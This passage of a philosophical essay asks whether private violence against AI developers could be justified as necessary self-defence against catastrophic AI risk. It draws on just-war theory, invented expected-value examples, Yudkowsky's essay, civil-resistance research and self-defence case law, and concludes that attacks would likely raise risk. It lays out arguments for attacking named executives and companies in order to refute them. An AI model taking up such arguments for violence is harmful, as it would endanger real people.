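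Aloyo's own objection to a rule that always puts peaceful means first is that they can kill more people than violent ones. He imagines a country that could achieve a just aim by war or by economic sanctions, with equal chances of success, where the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. The rule would require the sanctions. In support of the example, he cites research by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy by more than twice as much as major military conflicts did. He concludes that a government should consider how many innocent people each policy would harm, and how badly, instead of whether the policy is violent.

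This objection is weak in the AI case because lobbying, litigation and persuasion rarely kill anyone, though sanctions against a country that broke an AI treaty might be an exception. Aloyo also points out that if a country tries sanctions and they fail, its enemy may have used the time to arm, so that a later war kills more people or is less likely to succeed. That problem could arise with AI if lawful means worked too slowly, which depends on how fast the technology advances.

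### Comparing the options

The comparative test has no threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on war applies this test to diplomacy. If diplomacy would do less harm than war and is at least as likely to avert the threat, war is not a last resort. If diplomacy would do less harm but is also less likely to work, the government has to decide whether the reduction in harm justifies the lower chance of success. Under Lazar's definition of necessity, a person defending himself must make the same comparison.

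Under this test, the answer shifts gradually as the odds change, as it did for the defender who could either disarm his attacker or shoot her. Nobody needs to identify the exact odds at which it changes.

Aloyo accepts the comparison but wants to drop last resort as a separate condition. He uses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality, which requires that a war's benefits outweigh its harms and that a government choose the least harmful option that passes this test. A government that obeyed both rules would avoid unnecessary harm. Steinhoff also wants to treat the necessity of going to war as part of proportionality.

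Uniacke thinks this confuses two kinds of judgement. Judging whether force is necessary mainly means predicting what would happen with it and without it, if people did something else instead. Judging whether it is proportionate means comparing the value of what it would protect with the value of what it would destroy. Her example is Dudley and Stephens, the 1884 English trial of two sailors who killed their cabin boy for food while adrift after a shipwreck. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before being rescued, but the court still denied that killing him was the lesser evil.

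Although this dispute is partly about labels, since everyone involved opposes needless harm, keeping the two judgements apart helps expose a bad argument for attacking AI developers. Someone who says that one death is nothing beside human extinction has compared two values without predicting whether the death would make extinction less likely.

Uniacke also insists on asking what an act is necessary *for*. Almost any act is necessary for some sufficiently narrow goal. An attack might be the only way to close an office for one night, but nobody's survival depends on that closure. The advocate of force has to show that the attack is necessary to lower the risk of a catastrophe, and that effect is much harder to predict than an office closure.

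Critics often object that the comparative test calls for estimates nobody can make. Walzer gives a related reason for treating war as a last resort: it regularly brings horrors that nobody foresaw. Aloyo answers that a careful comparison already allows for surprises, and that peaceful policies have unforeseen effects too. Aloyo is right about what a perfect judge would do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on war notes that people almost always overestimate the chance that military force will succeed and overlook its side effects. The entry concludes that international law must keep its restrictions on starting wars, even though the comparison could in principle favour an early war, and cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a warning. A private attacker is prone to the same errors and has no cabinet, parliament or military staff to correct them.

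### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and the example is meant only to show which quantities matter.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent, and a lawful campaign has a 10 percent chance of removing that risk entirely. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 2 percentage points (10 percent of 20). Suppose also that an attack on a company has a 1 percent chance of causing a delay that would lower the risk by half a percentage point. On average, the attack lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points.

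The attack may also damage the campaign, for instance by turning legislators against everyone associated with the cause. If it cuts the campaign's chance of success from 10 percent to 9 percent, the campaign averts 1.8 points of risk instead of 2. That loss of 0.2 points is larger than the 0.005 points the attack averts, so the attack increases the risk overall.

The loss would still exceed the gain if the campaign had a 1 percent chance of success, which an advocate of force might find more realistic than 10 percent. If the attack cut that chance to 0.9 percent, the campaign would avert 0.18 points instead of 0.2. The loss of 0.02 points is four times the gain.

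| Percentage points of risk | Campaign with a 10% chance | Campaign with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Averted by the campaign alone | 2 | 0.2 |
| Averted by the campaign after an attack | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Averted by the attack itself | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Effect of the attack on total risk | Raises it by 0.195 | Raises it by 0.015 |

(The table ignores a tiny overlap, since a delay would be worthless if the campaign had already removed the risk.)

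Weak lawful means therefore don't make force necessary, because force has to do better than they do. In the second case it does worse, even though the campaign is nearly hopeless. The other tests could miss this, since a 5 percent threshold would exclude the weak campaign as an alternative, and the exhaustion test would exclude it once people had tried it and failed.

The result depends on how much the attack is assumed to damage the campaign. If the attack did no damage, it would lower the risk by 0.005 points. If it also drew attention to the danger and raised the campaign's chance of success from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, it would lower the risk by a further 0.02 points. And if the campaign's chance were below 0.25 percent to begin with, cutting it by a tenth would raise the risk by less than the attack lowered it.

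But the attack's gain disappears if the stronger campaign's chance of success falls even slightly, from 10 percent to 9.975 percent, or the weaker one's from 1 percent to 0.975 percent. Which assumption is realistic depends on evidence about backlash and about whether other people and companies would replace whatever an attack disrupted.

Even if an attack did no damage to the campaign, lowering the risk slightly would not make it necessary. The person planning it could avert the same 0.005 points without hurting anyone by working for the campaign and raising its chance of success from 10 percent to 10.025 percent. If he doubts that one more volunteer could make that much difference, he should also question his estimate that one attacker has a 1 percent chance of delaying an industry with several leading companies in more than one country.

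### What extreme stakes change

The size of a possible catastrophe does not show that force is necessary to prevent it, though many arguments for force depend on that size. About eight billion people are alive today, so reducing extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points would save 400,000 lives on average, and killing one executive might seem easy to justify by comparison. But this calculation assumes that the killing would reduce the risk. The company could replace the executive and continue its work, and the violence could discredit lawful efforts to make AI safer. The calculation also fails to show that regulation, litigation or public pressure would do less to reduce the risk, so it does not justify the killing.

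The same multiplication applies to the attack's losses. Damaging the stronger campaign in the example loses 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million lives on average. Damaging the weaker one loses 0.02 points, or 1.6 million lives. Anyone who counts the 400,000 has to count these losses as well.

If *N* is the number of lives at stake, *g* is the amount by which an attack directly lowers the probability of catastrophe, and *l* is the amount by which it raises that probability by damaging lawful efforts, then the attack saves *N* × (*g* − *l*) lives on average. If *l* is larger than *g*, the result is negative, and increasing *N* makes it worse. Counting all future generations in *N* therefore makes the expected gain or loss far larger, but doesn't make the attack any more likely to help.

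The stakes do matter if *g* is larger than *l*, because they affect whether the gain is great enough to justify harming somebody. Lazar is right that any increase in the chance of success counts for more when more lives are at stake, but so does any decrease. High stakes also make mistakes more harmful. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in estimating *g* − *l* would put the expected number of lives saved off by 800,000, and nobody can predict the political effects of an attack nearly that precisely.

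If a guessed probability multiplied by billions of lives could justify violence, anyone could justify almost any violent act by imagining a large enough disaster and claiming a tiny chance of preventing it. Many people take this as a sign that such calculations shouldn't settle whether to kill, even when they favour killing.

### Acting while unsure whether force helps or harms

Under the evidence-relative standard, someone who can't tell whether an attack would damage the campaign must still count the possible damage, because a reasonable person with the same evidence would give it some weight. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the attack would do the stronger campaign no harm, and a 10 percent chance that it would cut the campaign's chance of success from 10 percent to 9. The average loss is then 0.1 percentage points, four times what the attack gains. The gain would exceed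 the loss only if he were more than 97.5 percent sure that the attack would do no damage.

He should also count the possibility that the attack would help the campaign. If he thought help and harm were equally likely and equally large, they would cancel out, leaving the 0.005 points, which he also guessed. But he would need evidence that they are equally likely, because not knowing the odds is no reason to assume they are even.

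Philosophers have paid little attention to how much evidence a defender needs. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, observed that defensive force always comes before the act it is meant to prevent, yet almost none of the literature said how probable that act has to be. Lazar's *In dubious battle*, one of the exceptions, considers two ways of deciding whether to kill without knowing all the relevant facts. Under the first, which resembles the rule in criminal trials, a defender may kill only if he is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the killing is permissible. The second uses decision theory, which weights how good or bad each possible outcome would be by its probability.

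A person who wanted to attack an AI developer would have great trouble meeting the criminal standard. Suppose he is 80 percent sure that developers pose an unjustified threat, and equally sure that his target is liable, that the attack would lower the risk, and that no lawful means would do as well. If these judgements are independent, he should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true, so he would more likely than not be killing someone wrongly.

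Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* rejects thresholds of this kind and endorses the decision-theoretic approach, under which 41 percent doesn't automatically forbid the attack. The attacker has to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. He might kill a person who wasn't liable, achieve nothing by it, and weaken a campaign that could have helped. Those outcomes count heavily against the attack even at moderate odds, so the approach is more flexible than the criminal standard but not much more permissive in his case.

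Like Lazar, Statman (2011, *Can wars be fought justly?*) would relax the necessity condition for soldiers, since most fighting would otherwise be unjust. He suggests a contractualist view, which bases moral rules on a kind of agreement and is more permissive when the targets are combatants. AI developers aren't combatants, so his proposal doesn't support a private attack on them.

An uncertain person can also look for more evidence. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* describes three people under attack who could survive without killing anyone only if they acted together. Suppose two of them have good evidence that everyone will cooperate, and the third has none. Lazar thinks killing might be necessary for the third and unnecessary for the other two. A person who believes lawful campaigns are hopeless because nobody will support them is in a much better position than the third defender, since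 he has time to ask people and find out.

### Who has to prove what

In *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, Lango (2014) argues that whoever proposes to use armed force must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it satisfies the principles of just war. In American courts, this standard is stricter than the ordinary civil one, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than false, but less strict than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Lango intends his principles to cover every kind of armed conflict, including revolutions.

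According to Aloyo, Lango's version of last resort applies to each sufficiently detailed plan for nonmilitary action. The person proposing force has to show that the plan would fail, be disproportionate, or be substantially more awful than fighting. An advocate of force against AI developers would have to explain why each specific bill, lawsuit or agreement would do worse than violence, not just say that politics is hopeless. The advocate would also need evidence about what the violence would achieve.

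Lango's standard is a threshold, and Lazar has argued against thresholds. The two views are compatible if they serve different purposes. Lazar explains what makes it reasonable to kill when the facts are uncertain. A burden of proof can guard against people who wrongly believe they have reasoned that way. Someone who has already decided to attack will tend to overestimate his chances of success, and the victim may be dead before anyone else can check his reasoning.

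An advocate of force could reply that developers should have to prove their models safe, because they are the ones imposing a risk on everybody else. This is a good argument for regulation, since a government has a strong reason to stop a company from building or releasing a model that the company can't show is safe. But a company's failure to prove its model safe is no evidence that attacking the company would make anyone safer. The attacker also proposes to do something dangerous and has to answer for it. The precautionary principle, which some lawyers invoke to argue that states must regulate AI before the science is certain, likewise doesn't support an attack whose effects nobody knows.

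A person whose attacker is coming at him with a knife can see the threat and would die if he stopped to investigate, so it would be absurd to ask him for clear and convincing evidence. Steinhoff asks defenders to take fair precautions, and which precautions are fair must depend partly on how much time they have. A person planning to attack an AI developer has time to check his beliefs. If he still can't tell whether an attack would raise or lower the risk, he hasn't shown that it is necessary, and he must not carry it out.

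## Whether private force would reduce AI risk

An attack on an AI developer could lower the risk of catastrophe only by delaying dangerous work, and it could raise the risk by damaging lawful efforts to prevent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that the delay would have almost no value and that the attack would damage those efforts. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the essay in April, soon after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

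### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky believes that an AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone if a company built it any time soon, but he argues that private violence couldn't prevent this.

He first argues that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, unlike smoking rules, which can vary by city. Cigarette smoke harms people near the smoker, but a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California as surely as one built next door. Driving an AI company out of one city would therefore not protect the people who live there.

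He also thinks the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia can't make enough to meet demand. And if the person about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different discovery a few months later.

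Slowing part of the AI field doesn't make people proportionately safer. Each coal-fired power station prevented keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, so preventing half of them achieves roughly half the benefit of preventing them all. Yudkowsky argues that closing 5 percent of AI research, by contrast, would not save 5 percent of the people whom a superintelligence would kill, but would only delay everyone's death slightly.

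Finally, he argues that a cause loses the sympathy of the public and politicians when people use violence for it. He infers this partly because some supporters of rapid AI development taunt people worried about AI for not being violent. He writes that if these supporters thought violence would really hurt the industry, they would fear it and not encourage it. This is weak evidence, because people also taunt opponents to make them look insincere, and a commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke.

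Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it worked. According to one commenter, he said he had not claimed this and referred people to an older essay of his on why good ends don't justify such means.

### Lawful and private force

Yudkowsky does want governments to use force if they have to. He proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons.

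In Yudkowsky's view, people can predict lawful force and avoid it, even when the law is unjust, whereas private violence can come from anyone, for reasons nobody can learn in advance. He wants governments to announce the treaty's penalties so clearly that they never have to impose them. He also wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, which would forbid him, like everyone else, to build a superintelligence.

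Two commenters objected that states don't always use force predictably. One, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Another pointed out that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules he was violating, so a group outside the government can sometimes follow the rules more faithfully than the government does. These examples show that state force can be unpredictable and nonstate force predictable. They don't support the case for a lone attacker, since an AI developer couldn't learn the attacker's rules or whether obeying them would keep anyone safe.

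### The value of delay

Because AI developers are replaceable, a delay would be short, but it would still have some value. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that if Google's AI laboratory closed while it was in the lead, the world might gain months to pass laws or learn how to control AI. Yudkowsky concedes a delay of a few months in his own example.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 3 percent chance each year of agreeing to an effective treaty, and that they have five years before it is too late. Their chance of agreeing in time is about 14 percent. An attack that delayed the whole field by a month would raise that chance by about 0.2 percentage points. But if the attack also lowered the yearly chance from 3 percent to 2.9 percent, that would reduce the chance of agreeing in time by about 0.4 points, twice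 the gain from the extra month.

The month is also a generous assumption, because the commenter imagined a whole laboratory closing, which an attack on one person would not achieve. Even a serious setback to one company would delay the field only if its rivals slowed down too, and it might put a less careful company in the lead.

A harder objection for Yudkowsky is that his premises seem to count against lawful means too. State laws and voluntary pauses by single companies are partial measures, and if partial measures are worthless, campaigning for them looks as futile as an attack. He accepts some of this, and says that keeping data centres out of one state won't stop the end of the world. But he also describes telling people who had proposed a national halt to new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans from a data centre abroad. They later added to their proposal a ban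 on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar rules.

A partial law can grow in this way because other legislators can copy it and negotiators can build on it. Another commenter wrote that some local efforts help build a coalition for a global agreement, and that political violence makes such a coalition harder to build. The replaceability premise therefore shows only that neither lawful means nor force can do much by slowing a single company. Evidence about public and political reactions is needed to show that lawful means are better.

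Replaceability also makes it harder to argue that an individual developer is liable to harm. AI researchers often say that if they resigned, someone else would do the work. Yudkowsky thinks this is true, whether or not it excuses them. If it is, harming one of them would barely reduce the threat. On Helen Frowe's view, a person is not liable to harm that wouldn't help avert the threat.

### Fear and investment

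Violence might work by frightening people instead of removing them. Several of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that attacks could change the industry's incentives, since executives want money and prestige but don't want to die. Investors might also prefer a business that doesn't attract attackers.

Fear of attack might well drive some people out of AI development. But the first to leave would probably be the most easily alarmed, who may also be the most worried about what they are building. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a conflict would promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation. It adds that executives who feared for their lives might hurry to build more powerful AI to feel safe. That prediction is speculative, since frightened people sometimes retreat. But companies can pay for more security, and governments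 that consider AI vital to national power would have a reason to protect those companies.

History gives little reason to think that fear will hold back a whole technology. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, waged a campaign of violence against technology in the United States from 1978 to 1996, and the computer industry grew enormously in those years. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a rise in extremist hostility to technology over the past fifteen years, in which most attacks on AI-related targets went largely unnoticed. Investment in AI rose sharply over the same period. It might have grown faster without the attacks, but any effect was too small to see.

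The LessWrong essay also points out that violence would move the dispute from argument, where critics of AI can compete, to physical force, where states are overwhelmingly stronger. Small groups of terrorists can be very hard for a state to defeat, as a commenter replied, but a group can avoid capture for years without changing what governments or companies do.

### Violent movements that won

Some violent movements have succeeded. Yudkowsky's commenters mentioned the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union. His claim was narrower than their examples suggest, because he said nonviolent movements do better especially in states with functioning police. The revolutionaries also raised armies to replace a government. Stopping AI the same way would require defeating the United States, China and any other country that protected its AI companies. One commenter observed that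 this would be much harder than winning a legislative vote.

Violent and nonviolent campaigns have both had famous successes and failures, so individual examples can't show which method usually works better. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

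Stephan and Chenoweth think that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones because more people are willing to join them and because a government that attacks unarmed people loses support. The second explanation fits their finding that, among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. They had also predicted that soldiers and police would be more likely to abandon a government that faced a nonviolent campaign, but they found no significant difference.

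A later and larger count, in Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), covers 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019. It counts a success only if it came within a year of the campaign's peak.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from about 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent since 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to 8 percent, so nonviolent campaigns went from being twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely.

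Chenoweth blames the decline mainly on changes in the movements, which have become smaller, rely too much on street demonstrations and social media, and more often tolerate a violent fringe. Between the 1970s and 2010, about a third of nonviolent movements had one, and in the following decade more than half did. Movements with some armed violence at the edges tend to succeed less often, because the violence gives a government an excuse to repress everyone. The causation could partly run the other way, since people may turn violent when a movement is already failing.

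Violence by a movement's fringe might also help its moderates, an argument that Chenoweth and Schock (2015) describe and scholars call the positive radical flank effect. Moderates look less threatening beside a violent group, and a government that wants to end a crisis may make a deal with them. For AI, the argument would be that companies and officials would rather negotiate with PauseAI than face attackers. But a deal with moderates helps only if they can reduce the violence, and PauseAI has no control over strangers who act alone. Chenoweth's later article cites the 2015 study among the evidence that armed fringes make success less likely.

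### Regime change and policy change

Most people who worry about AI want a new law or treaty, not the overthrow of a government, and the campaign figures cover very few campaigns for such changes. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights movement. Chenoweth notes that her statistics leave out most of the thousands of campaigns for policy changes that took place in the period.

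The two methods in the data also differ from the options in the AI case. Stephan and Chenoweth define nonviolent resistance as action outside ordinary politics, including strikes and boycotts, and distinguish it from lobbying, elections and legislation, so their figures don't directly measure the effects of lobbying a legislature or suing a company. The figures also cover movements far larger than any that has formed over AI. Since 2010 the average nonviolent campaign has involved 1.3 percent of a country's population at its peak, which in the United States would be more than four million people.

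Most of the violent cases come from lists of civil wars and insurgencies, and the main list includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. An attack by one person or a small group is closer to terrorism. Stephan and Chenoweth cite a study by Max Abrahms that found terrorist groups achieved their policy objectives only 7 percent of the time. Abrahms still thought terrorism worked better than nonviolent resistance, but the comparison of campaigns gives little reason to believe this.

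The research therefore doesn't show how likely a campaign about AI would be to succeed. But it undermines the assumption that violence is more effective than peaceful methods, even for organised movements with thousands of fighters. A lone attacker lacks their resources and can't offer peace in exchange for a concession.

#### Selection and publication bias

The comparison may overstate the success of nonviolence because historians are more likely to record a peaceful movement that grew large than one that police crushed in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. They asked experts to look for failed movements missing from their data and tested their results in several ways, but they could not count movements that left no record.

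The bias would have to be large to erase the gap. If the violent figure is right, the two success rates would be equal only if there were about one forgotten failure for every nonviolent campaign on the list. That isn't impossible, but small violent groups that police broke up early are also missing, because their conflicts never became wars, and adding them would lower the violent success rate too.

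Movements also choose their methods for reasons that affect their chances. People may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest would have been hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still did better after accounting for the type of government, its use of repression and its military strength. Those adjustments reduce this bias, but campaigns also differ in ways that are harder to measure.

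One of Yudkowsky's commenters claimed that violent movements hide or excuse their violence after they win, and that governments prefer people to believe that violence fails. This could distort the record of small acts of intimidation, but it is much less likely to distort the record of wars, and about a quarter of the violent campaigns in the data already count as successes.

Scholars have published several papers showing that violent protest works, although the same commenter suspected that nobody wants to write or publish one. Stephan and Chenoweth were challenging what they described as the prevailing view among political scientists at the time, that violence was more effective. Publication bias could still exaggerate the advantage of nonviolence, especially in small studies.

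### Protest and public opinion in democracies

Research on American protest is closer to the AI case, because the protesters wanted new policies from an elected government. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violence by protesters moved news coverage and public concern away from civil rights and towards crime and disorder.

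It is hard to tell whether violence changes votes, because places with riots may differ from other places in ways that also affect elections. Wasow addresses this by using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets whatever their politics and so can separate places that had less violence by chance from places that had less for political reasons. He estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, and that this probably decided the presidential election for Richard Nixon, who campaigned on law and order. The range is wide, and the estimate depends on rain having affected votes only by keeping people from protesting.

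Other studies that Wasow reviews found that unrest brought gains. William Gamson found in 1975 that unruly American groups succeeded more often than peaceful ones, though he suggested that this might hold only where the public didn't see their violence as deviant. His cases also ended in 1945, before television. Richard Fording found that under certain conditions, political violence by Black Americans led to more spending on aid for poor families. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that a riot in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for liberal ballot measures on education.

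These findings are about unrest involving large numbers of people with visible grievances, whom politicians could placate with money or services. A politician can't prevent another attack by a lone stranger in the same way, and might not want to be seen trying. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the lessons of the 1960s to today, because racial attitudes and politics have changed and the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent unrest. His caution applies even more to AI, which doesn't divide American voters along the same lines.

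### Experiments on public support

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide at random who reads about which kind of protest. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a 2019 survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Participants supported a movement much more when it used nonviolent tactics than when it used violent ones, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally right and less because they expected it to work. If people react to AI campaigners the same way, an attacker could not win them over by persuading them that his attack had been effective.

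*Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the research on protest, compares four earlier reviews. One of them, a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, pooled many laboratory experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Articles about nonviolent protests increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. Articles about violent protests reduced support by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect.

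The laboratory results therefore support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. In the experiments, violence didn't help the cause, but it isn't clear that it did any harm. A commenter on his essay who had reviewed the research made much the same judgement, giving 80 percent odds that violent protests don't work, 40 percent odds that they backfire and 90 percent odds that peaceful protests work. The commenter knew of no good direct evidence on movements that mix the two. Participants in the experiments also read an article about a fictional protest, which is very different from living through months of news about a real attack.

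Even the weaker claim is a serious problem for an advocate of force. An attack with no political effect could lower the risk only through delay, and replaceability makes that delay short. The advocate also has to show that the attack works better than peaceful work, which the same experiments suggest does win support.

### Crackdowns and stigma

Violence could affect institutions as well as opinion. According to the LessWrong essay, governments would stop treating AI safety as a matter for public debate and hand it to security agencies, which make decisions in secret. Companies could cite the danger to their staff to justify canceling outside audits and restricting whistleblowers. Banks and web hosts might refuse to serve advocacy groups, and politicians might refuse to meet them. Opponents could even stage an attack and blame it on the movement. Any of these would weaken the regulation,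 litigation and persuasion meant to reduce the risk.

The essay gives no data for these predictions, and its author admitted in the comments to leaving out the strongest opposing case for fear of it being quoted out of context. The predictions are plausible, but some go too far. The essay predicts that a single act of violence would probably brand the whole movement as extremist for good, and that China would stop dealing with any movement linked to such an act. But five months after the attack on Altman's home, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI. Governments negotiate with each other, so a crime by a private person needn't stop them.

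Lawful action in the United States also continued after the attack. Over the next seven months, state governments sued OpenAI, the FTC sent subpoenas to two AI companies, and Altman himself agreed that the industry should slow down. But the attack hurt nobody, and that summer's accidents soon gave people other reasons to worry about AI, so this doesn't show how people would react to an attack that killed someone.

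A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that a separate violent faction might not hurt the mainstream movement, just as radical environmental groups have done little harm to ordinary climate campaigners. That example is mixed, because a few arsons and acts of sabotage were enough to make "ecoterrorist" a common word, and opponents have applied it to people who never damaged anything. PauseAI likewise had to correct the impression that the man accused of the April attack was one of its followers, even though it had condemned the attack.

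### Reactions to the attack in April 2026

Lubrano's article, published two months after the attack, describes online sympathy for the attacker, including a comment that such attacks should happen every night. He worries that this sympathy could encourage imitators. These comments don't show how most people reacted, because commenters are self-selected and Lubrano cites no poll. People can also enjoy an executive's misfortune without supporting a law.

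Later surveys can't easily fill the gap. The AP-NORC poll in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast came after the attack on Hugging Face and months of news about runaway AI agents. Even if concern had risen since April, nobody could tell from that poll whether or how the attack had affected it.

Lubrano also notes that researchers have no comprehensive global database of attacks on technology and have often misclassified the attacks they do record. This makes it hard to test either side's claims about what such violence achieves. He recommends protecting the people and places at risk while continuing to engage with lawful critics, because treating those critics as extremists could lead more people to turn to violence. If officials ignored that advice, they would mostly harm people who had never supported an attack.

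## Whether rapid AI progress makes lawful means too slow

An advocate of force could accept that laws, lawsuits and campaigns usually do more good than violence, and still argue that AI is advancing too fast for them to work. Legislatures and courts can take years, and an AI system that nobody can control might arrive sooner. People who strike before an attack has begun have long argued, similarly, that they could not wait.

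### Imminence and the captive

Most American states permit defensive force only against an imminent threat, meaning harm that is about to happen. The criminal law scholar George Fletcher illustrates the rule in FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense*. A man who kills a loan shark for threatening to kill him in two weeks has no defence, but he may have one if the loan shark came to his house, pointed a gun at him and told him to say his prayers.

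It is less obvious why the date should matter morally. Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* discusses an example from another legal scholar, Paul Robinson. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive could kill him and escape. Hardly anyone thinks the captive must wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. The case is even clearer if the killing is still a week away but the captive can escape only today, perhaps because the kidnapper is about to move him to a locked cellar.

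Robinson concludes that the legal test should be whether the defender has to act now, not whether the attacker is acting now. The Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, takes this approach by requiring that force be "immediately necessary". Under its commentary, a defender could use force to stop an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, even though the attack would come later.

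Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, argues that imminence matters only as evidence of necessity. The further off a threat is, the more chances there are to prevent it without violence, so force against a distant threat is usually unnecessary. When force really is necessary, he thinks the date is irrelevant. He imagines an astronaut whose colleague is about to cut his tether. His suit would keep him alive for two more days, but nobody could rescue him, so he may shoot her before she cuts it. (One could say instead that the threat is imminent and only the death is delayed. Allhoff grants that this reading is plausible.)

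Allhoff uses the same idea to reinterpret real cases. In 1978 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled against Schroeder, a prisoner who had stabbed a violent cellmate to whom he owed gambling money. The cellmate had said he might collect some of the debt that night while Schroeder slept. The court said that the assault Schroeder feared wasn't imminent, while a dissenting judge answered that nobody could expect him to stay awake every night. Allhoff thinks both sides missed the main problem, which is that Schroeder could have asked the warden for help. The prison had ignored his earlier request for a transfer, but that didn't show a new request would fail. If a new request had been certain to fail, Allhoff thinks Schroeder perhaps should have won.

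### The Norman case

Allhoff finds *State v. Norman* much harder. According to Ferzan, J.T. Norman abused his wife Judy for some twenty years, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. She left several times, and each time he found her, took her home and beat her. In the last two days of his life, the police came, but she was too afraid to file a complaint. During those two days she also attempted suicide, and he forced her to come home while she was applying for welfare. Her mother called the sheriff's department, but nobody came. That night she shot him while he slept.

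A jury convicted Judy Norman of voluntary manslaughter for killing her husband while he slept. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard her claim of self-defence. In *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina reversed that decision. It found that her sleeping husband posed no imminent threat and said she had had "ample time and opportunity" to use other means.

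Allhoff would ask whether she had other means of protecting herself, not whether her husband was asleep. She was physically able to leave the house, and did so that night to take her grandchild to safety. But she had good reason to think that leaving would not protect her, and Allhoff isn't sure that her claim should have failed. Her case supports the view that an imminence requirement can demand too much, since a woman who waits until a stronger man attacks her may no longer be able to defend herself.

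### Whether imminence matters in itself

Ferzan agrees that the captive may kill his kidnapper, but she denies that this makes imminence a mere proxy for necessity. Kidnapping is itself a grave, ongoing wrong. If the captive can't escape without killing, he may kill even if the kidnapper plans to release him for a ransom, so his right doesn't depend on a prediction about what the kidnapper will do later. Ferzan thinks Judy Norman was also a hostage if she couldn't escape.

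In Ferzan's view, self-defence is a response to aggression, and imminence identifies the conduct that makes somebody an aggressor. Without an imminence requirement, people would be allowed to kill others who had done nothing and planned nothing. She describes a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always carries a gun and draws faster than the man does. The man believes that the wife will eventually confess, that the friend will then try to kill him, and that he won't be able to stop him. If necessity were enough to justify killing, the man would be allowed to shoot his friend now, before the friend knew about the affair.

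Allhoff replies that the man could move away or ask the police for protection. When pressed, he accepts that the man may shoot if neither would work. Many readers will find that hard to believe, because the friend hasn't done anything yet. But it is also hard to tell the man that he must wait to be killed.

Ferzan adds a case in which there is a 30 percent chance that a man will try to kill his enemy. The enemy has a 70 percent chance of saving himself if he acts now. Later the attack will be 70 percent likely, but his chance of saving himself will have fallen to 30 percent. A rule that lets people act as early as effective defence requires would let him act now, even though seven times out of ten the man he attacked would never have tried to kill him.

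AI developers are a poor fit for Ferzan's idea of an aggressor because they don't intend to hurt anyone. An advocate of force could answer that exposing people to a risk of extinction already wrongs them, just as confinement already wrongs a kidnapper's captive. Even if so, the wrongs differ, because killing the kidnapper would free the captive, while killing a developer wouldn't free anyone from the risk if the work continued. Ferzan's view therefore adds an objection to private force. The time-pressure argument has its best chance under Allhoff's view, which leaves only the question of necessity.

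### Preventive war

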